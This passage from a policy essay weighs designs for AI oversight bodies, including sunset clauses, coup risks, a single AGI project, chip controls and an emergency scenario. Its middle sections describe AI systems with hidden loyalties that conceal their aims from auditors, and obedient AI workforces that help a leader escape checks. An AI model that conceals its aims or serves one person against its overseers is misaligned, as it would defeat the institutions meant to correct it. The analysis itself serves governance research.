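Automatic release also lets a regulator favor the industry by doing nothing. It is risky, too, when an office has too few staff. Suppose the office reviewing Halden's model finishes one review every ten days and receives its eleven applications together. With a 30-day limit, it would finish three, and eight models would go on sale untested. A single extension, with written reasons and notice to Congress, would reduce that danger. The office should also review the most capable models first, following an order of priority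 it published beforehand.

Orders should expire unless officials justify the restriction again. The FRONTIER Act does this for emergency orders, but it doesn't limit how many times the Secretary could renew a final order. Each renewal needs a new finding, but that requirement will only be a check if somebody reads the finding.

### Can a sunset clause become routine?

A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This should help against capture and misuse, because a regulator that has behaved badly has to ask for its powers again. The record of Section 702, an American surveillance power, suggests that sunset clauses work slowly at best.

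| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Renewed the power for five years without significant changes |
| End of 2017 | Extended it for a few weeks, then renewed it for six years with modest limits |
| End of 2023 | Extended it for four months through the annual defence bill, then renewed it for two years with broader reforms |
| April 2026 | Extended it briefly, then let it lapse on 12 June |

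One of the modest limits of 2018 required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases. By 2023 the FBI had never obtained one. In April 2024 an amendment requiring warrants for most searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress passed other limits instead, and the FBI's compliance improved. Without the deadline, Congress probably would not have voted on any of these measures.

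But every renewal came close to the deadline or after a short extension, when supporters could warn that the country was about to lose a vital source of intelligence. That warning becomes more persuasive the longer agencies use a power. Even the lapse in June had more to do with distrust of Bill Pulte than with how the programme had worked, and collection continued under existing court orders.

Sunsets occasionally end a power. In March 2020 Congress let lapse another surveillance provision that had made it easier for the FBI to obtain business records, and never restored it. An AI law could make a real decision about renewal more likely by requiring an inspector general's report six months before the expiry date, a separate vote outside the defence bill, and an early end to any orders still in force when the power expires.

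It also matters which parts of a law expire. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause. Adding one to the emergency powers would make a Secretary account for their use, but adding one to the audit duties would help an industry that wants less oversight, since blocking a renewal is usually easier than repealing a law. The same effect would protect the states under the draft Great American AI Act, whose ban on state laws about AI development would end after three years. If Congress could not agree on a replacement, the states would get their powers back.

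## One national authority or several

A sunset clause works only if the legislature can still refuse to renew the power. Most other remedies also depend on people outside the regulator who can change it, and on people inside who will testify or hand over documents. Both groups existed when Congress investigated political spying in the 1970s and when Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after Fukushima. If advanced AI let a leader do without these people, captured AI oversight could be much harder to fix than earlier cases were.

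*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

### Governing without other people's consent

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar attempt such an explanation in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report covers military coups and "executive coups", in which a head of government removes the checks on their power one at a time.

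Between 1950 and 2010 more than 200 coups succeeded, some with only a few battalions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on the scholar Naunihal Singh to explain how coups succeed. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army tends to go along. But the new rulers still need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed over power because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it governed.

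AI could remove this dependence in three ways. The simplest is a workforce of AI systems that obey one leader. Soldiers in mature democracies are mostly loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be, which is a large part of why coups there are so rare. A leader who could replace enough soldiers and officials with these systems would no longer have to persuade them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI that controls weapons could allow the same kind of disobedience. It suggests that countries might want their adversaries to keep humans in charge.

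An oversight body could acquire an obedient workforce for innocent reasons. The director of an office as short of testers as the one reviewing Halden's model would welcome AI inspectors. If those inspectors followed only the director's instructions, none of them would report an improper order to Congress. They would also make selective enforcement easier. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and an office with unlimited inspectors could pursue every small lapse by a critic.

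AI systems might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while secretly serving one person or group. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but a 2025 Forethought paper described this deception as basic and easy to discover. The paper warns that later versions may be much harder to detect, especially if the developer has better AI than its auditors, though it acknowledges that detection will also improve. An oversight body whose staff were corrupt or outmatched could make the problem worse by certifying such a system as safe, because ministries and the military would then trust it.

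Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems, which would give them abilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy that nobody else could match. A regulator that controls releases could cause this by approving a model for its own government and refusing it to everybody else.

| Condition | Already observed | Still a forecast | What an oversight body could supply |
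|---|---|---|---|
| AI staff loyal to a leader | Soldiers' loyalty to the constitution helps prevent coups | Governments replace so many people that refusals stop mattering | Automated inspectors that obey only the director |
| Hidden loyalties | Models can learn to conceal their aims in experiments | Auditors can't find the loyalty, and the system reaches the military | A false certificate of safety |
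| Exclusive access | Developers use models internally before release, and officials approved access lists in 2026 | The gap becomes large enough to overpower everyone else | A release rule that keeps rivals out |

The argument depends mostly on the forecasts. When the report appeared in April 2025, its authors thought AI was too limited to help much with a coup. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* argues that Anthropic's Mythos model has since made some routes more plausible, because a small group could use the model's hacking skills to disrupt a government at a critical moment. That revision is fair, but seizing an army by hacking would also require the army to rely heavily on autonomous weapons, and better hacking doesn't increase that reliance.

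Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a figure he calls "very made up". He imagines two uncertain steps, each with a probability of perhaps 40 per cent, which multiply to 16 per cent, and then wonders whether the figure should be higher because either a company or a president might try. A serious obstacle, he says, is that a modern military would use hundreds of different AI systems and its contractors would check them, so one compromised model might not give anybody control of the whole.

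A country can lose the means of correction without a sudden coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar warns that power could also concentrate gradually, without anyone deliberately grabbing it. An AI regulator could contribute by giving the government's allies slightly better access year after year. Voters could still reverse that, but the allies would have a larger advantage in each election.

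### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024) examines whether Western countries should merge their most advanced AI work into a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This is a different question from how many regulators a country should have, but it is related because a single project would put the developer and much of its oversight under the same government.

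Supporters of a single project expect it to reduce racing. Companies that fear losing to a competitor may skip safety work, and merging the Western companies would end the competition among them. It would also pool their chips, which might lengthen the United States' lead over China and give it more time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous.

However, regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies an incentive to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible, and a single project would lose both incentives. China might respond to an American merger by merging its own projects, and the American project might become bureaucratic, either of which could reduce the American lead. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause the work.

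Another reason to merge is security, since a single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, so foreign agencies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than the companies it replaced, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought finds it unclear whether a merger would make theft less likely overall, since the government could instead impose strong security on several companies.

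A single body would also be easier to hold responsible. If a dangerous system escaped, Congress would know whom to question, whereas three companies and four agencies could blame one another. But this helps only if Congress can find out what happened, and a merger would remove many of the people who could tell Congress.

The main argument against a single project is that it would have to audit itself. Checking an advanced model for hidden loyalties takes skill and equally good AI, which competitors have but most governments don't. A lone project would have to use its own AI systems, which might share the loyalty they were looking for. Two independent developers could check each other's models. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's system could operate a military robot while another company's system could shut it down.

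Merging the companies into one project would also give anyone trying to seize control of AI a single target. The president's staff have limited attention, so they would probably become more closely involved with one project than with five companies. The project and the government would then be less independent of each other, and anyone who controlled both could deny the best AI to everybody else. To guard against this, the government could let many companies sell access to the project's models and require several bodies to oversee the project. But those protections would be easier to withdraw than competition, because they would depend on policy rather than on companies' need to survive.

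Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that a merger would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. The evidence is almost all reasoning about incentives, since nobody has run such a project for AI. Davidson later added that a carefully designed single project could still be safer than the present situation, in which few rules constrain company executives or a president who demands unrestricted access. He thinks several well-regulated projects would be safer still.

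This seems right. One regulator can oversee several developers and still leave their engineers free to notice each other's faults. But if that regulator alone decides who may operate, a leader who controls it can close the competitors one by one until only one project is left.

### Could strict chip controls entrench a government?

The most worrying version of a single authority would control compute as well as releases. David Schneider-Joseph, who has advised the US government on chip export controls, writes as thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, that such control could itself lead to permanent authoritarian rule. His argument goes roughly as follows:

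1. Some proposals to slow AI would require severe control over the world's compute.
2. No known technical method can stop only the dangerous uses of chips and leave nearly everyone else's privacy and freedom intact.
3. Whoever ran the controls would therefore hold great power over people and over a very valuable resource.
4. There is a substantial risk that political leaders would use this power to make their rule permanent, especially while democracies are weakening.
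5. This risk may be at least as great as the risk that the controls would prevent.

People already dispute whether the controls would be severe. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for joint American and Chinese regulation. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and eventually either country could halt the chips' work. Alexander compares this to American rules on addictive medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies but don't put ordinary people under general surveillance. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, and people don't have them in their laptops. By Plan A's estimate, training a single frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

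This is a good answer as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of specialised chips. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that regulators may have to monitor more compute over time, as developers learn to do dangerous things with less. Some campaigners already want a low limit. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts a ban on individuals owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the ban would affect few people today. Plan A allows for taxing consumer devices or redesigning their chips if production reached about twice its current level.

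Schneider-Joseph compares chips with uranium to show why the controls would be intrusive. Inspectors can monitor a power station's fuel without monitoring the people who use its electricity. But AI chips are general-purpose, so to find out whether someone is using them dangerously, inspectors have to look at what the chips are computing. He spent months searching for a method that would protect other users' privacy and concluded that there probably isn't one.

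His search is evidence that no method exists, but not proof. A regulator may not need one anyway, because it can count chips and register very large training runs without reading anybody's files. Finding out what people do with the chips is harder. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes on-chip monitoring as, at the very least, a security weakness that the government would impose on all frontier AI hardware, and warns that it could drive users into an underground market. The premise is therefore a strong objection to inspecting computations but a fairly weak one to registering data centres.

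Control over chips might not give anyone lasting power. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. If smugglers can get around the controls, a dictator can't rely on them either.

But leaky controls would also fail to stop a reckless developer, so this objection doesn't help supporters of strict regulation much. Incomplete controls can also still be useful to a leader. A criminal might train a small model on smuggled chips, but Halden could not, because it needs a large data centre and pays taxes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that whoever controls compute centrally could suppress academic and open-source research, and argues that better engineering alone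 can't resolve the political tensions.

A president who used a powerful chip regulator to cut off every critic's compute would still face elections, courts and soldiers who might refuse orders. Moving from that misuse to permanent rule therefore depends on the conditions in the coup report, and is much more plausible if the president can also replace the people who might resist.

Plan A aims to reduce the danger by spreading power. It would require developers to publish the research behind their models, and its supporters predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on training new open models, and omit the parts that spread it. Since the two parts would need separate laws or clauses,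 a leader would have an obvious reason to adopt only the first.

Nobody has measured either risk compared in the last premise. Davidson's guesses don't help, because his rough figure for AI taking over is also 10 per cent. Schneider-Joseph thinks severe controls are probably the greater danger but gives no estimate. He also accepts some export controls and checks on chip buyers, so he is warning only about severe controls. He compares their danger with that of a catastrophe caused by AI itself, but leaving AI uncontrolled might also concentrate power. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* argues that an American race against China would concentrate power considerably more than a deal between the two countries.

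### Power without a public authority

If no government oversees AI, a few companies will make many of the important decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites 2025 figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. With that share, three boards of directors could affect many institutions at once, although market share isn't political power, because customers can still change supplier.

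Outsiders know even less about the models that companies keep to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company could use its best systems internally to improve the next ones, widen its lead, and accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. Most of the team works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The paper also reviews more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and finds that most could, on some readings, already cover internal use. If so, regulators could begin to close this gap without waiting for new legislation.

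Anthropic's decision to give Mythos first to selected organisations is an example of private control. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* considers the decision responsible but objects that one company chose the recipients by its own criteria, with no agreed rules. The American government took over some of these decisions in June 2026 and didn't publish its criteria either. Public control therefore doesn't automatically make access fairer, but it does at least let voters and legislators remove the people responsible.

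*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the more extreme possibility that a leading company or country could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. This is a forecast, and so far competitors have caught up with each leading model fairly quickly. Even so, anyone who rejects all public controls because they might entrench a government should also explain what would stop a company from entrenching itself.

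Weak oversight could also lead to harsher oversight later. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that war, a pandemic or political turmoil would reduce scrutiny and let leaders deploy AI quickly under emergency powers. An AI disaster that killed thousands could create the kind of pressure that followed the September 11 attacks, and officials without a suitable law would have to improvise.

In the 2001 example, a surveillance law already existed, but President Bush bypassed its court. Laws passed before an emergency can fail to restrain the government during it, or can give it convenient tools. Legislating in advance is still better if the law limits officials' powers as well as granting them, because a legislature is unlikely to insist on limits in the week after a disaster.

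Public oversight can also give capable AI to branches of government other than the executive. Hadshar would like several branches to have the best systems, so that legislators and judges could check a president's claims themselves. Forethought's coup report similarly recommends giving auditors and legislators from all major parties monitored access to dangerous capabilities. Every additional user adds some risk of theft, but limiting access to the president's staff makes it easier for a president to seize power, and many leaders might try only if it were easy.

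### One emergency under three arrangements

Suppose Halden's model has been on sale for a month, and hospitals, banks and programmers depend on it. On a Friday evening, researchers report that a new technique makes the model give working instructions for shutting down electricity networks. Attackers have already used the technique against two towns. Halden says it can repair the model in five days and wants to keep selling it meanwhile. Each hour of delay in taking the model offline causes an average of $2 million in damage, after subtracting what taking it offline would cost users.

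Under the first arrangement, one national agency has all the authority, and its director can order a shutdown without anyone else's approval. Under the second, the agency needs three votes from a five-member board to order a shutdown, while states receive the same incident report and can ask a court to act. Under the third, a statute requires Halden to have a licensed private auditor and to follow its published emergency plan. The auditor can declare that the plan applies, but only a court can force Halden to comply.

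| Arrangement | How fast it acts | Who could misuse it | Who could stop the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agency | About 3 hours | The director, a president who can dismiss the director, or a company with influence over either | A court or Congress, usually after the order takes effect |
| Divided federal system | About 12 hours, or several days if a state has to go to court | A president who replaces the board, or a state official with a grudge | Other board members before the order, and courts or states afterwards |
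| Private auditors under a statute | About 4 hours if Halden cooperates, 3 days if it refuses | Halden, through the auditor's fees, or an official who threatens the auditor's licence | A second auditor, the licensing body or a court |

The times are invented, though a single American department did take two models offline within an evening in June 2026. On these figures, the delay costs $6 million under the single agency and $24 million under the divided system. Under private auditors, the delay costs $8 million if Halden cooperates and $144 million if it doesn't.

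The arrangements differ more when somebody is acting in bad faith. In the first case, the report is false and the head of government wants to punish Halden's founder. The single agency can shut the model down before anyone tests the claim. In the divided system, three honest board members would be enough to block the order, but one might not be. The private auditor gives Halden the most protection because no official can order the shutdown directly, although the licensing body could threaten the auditor.

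If the report is true and Halden's founder is the president's friend, the single agency may do nothing, and no other authority can act in its place. The private auditor may also hesitate if Halden pays its fees and can replace it. The divided system does best in this case, because a state attorney general who doesn't need the president's approval can take the evidence to a judge. The friendship could still delay action by days while the attacks continued.

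By a rough calculation, the single agency's speed is worth the added risk only if one act of misuse does less than $300 million of harm. Compared with the divided system, the single agency saves nine hours, or $18 million, per emergency. If such an emergency happens every two years, that is $9 million a year. Suppose a lone director has a 5 per cent chance of misusing the power each year and the board about 2 per cent, as in the earlier quorum example. The single agency then adds 3 percentage points of risk a year, and dividing $9 million by 0.03 gives the $300 million threshold.

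A 45-day shutdown would cost Halden about $130 million, and on that measure alone the single agency is the better choice. It is the worse choice if misuse also helps a leader stay in office unlawfully or frightens other developers into serving the government, because that harm is far larger and may be irreversible. The financial cost is also an inadequate measure in emergencies, since a few hours could matter more than anything else if the model were helping somebody release a pathogen.

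The two dangers don't require the same amount of power, though. Congress could let the director order a three-day pause alone and require the board's votes for anything longer, with no second pause on the same evidence. A malicious pause would cost Halden about $9 million. A genuine one would stop the attacks as quickly as the single agency could, if the director was willing to order it. If the director wasn't, a state could still go to court.
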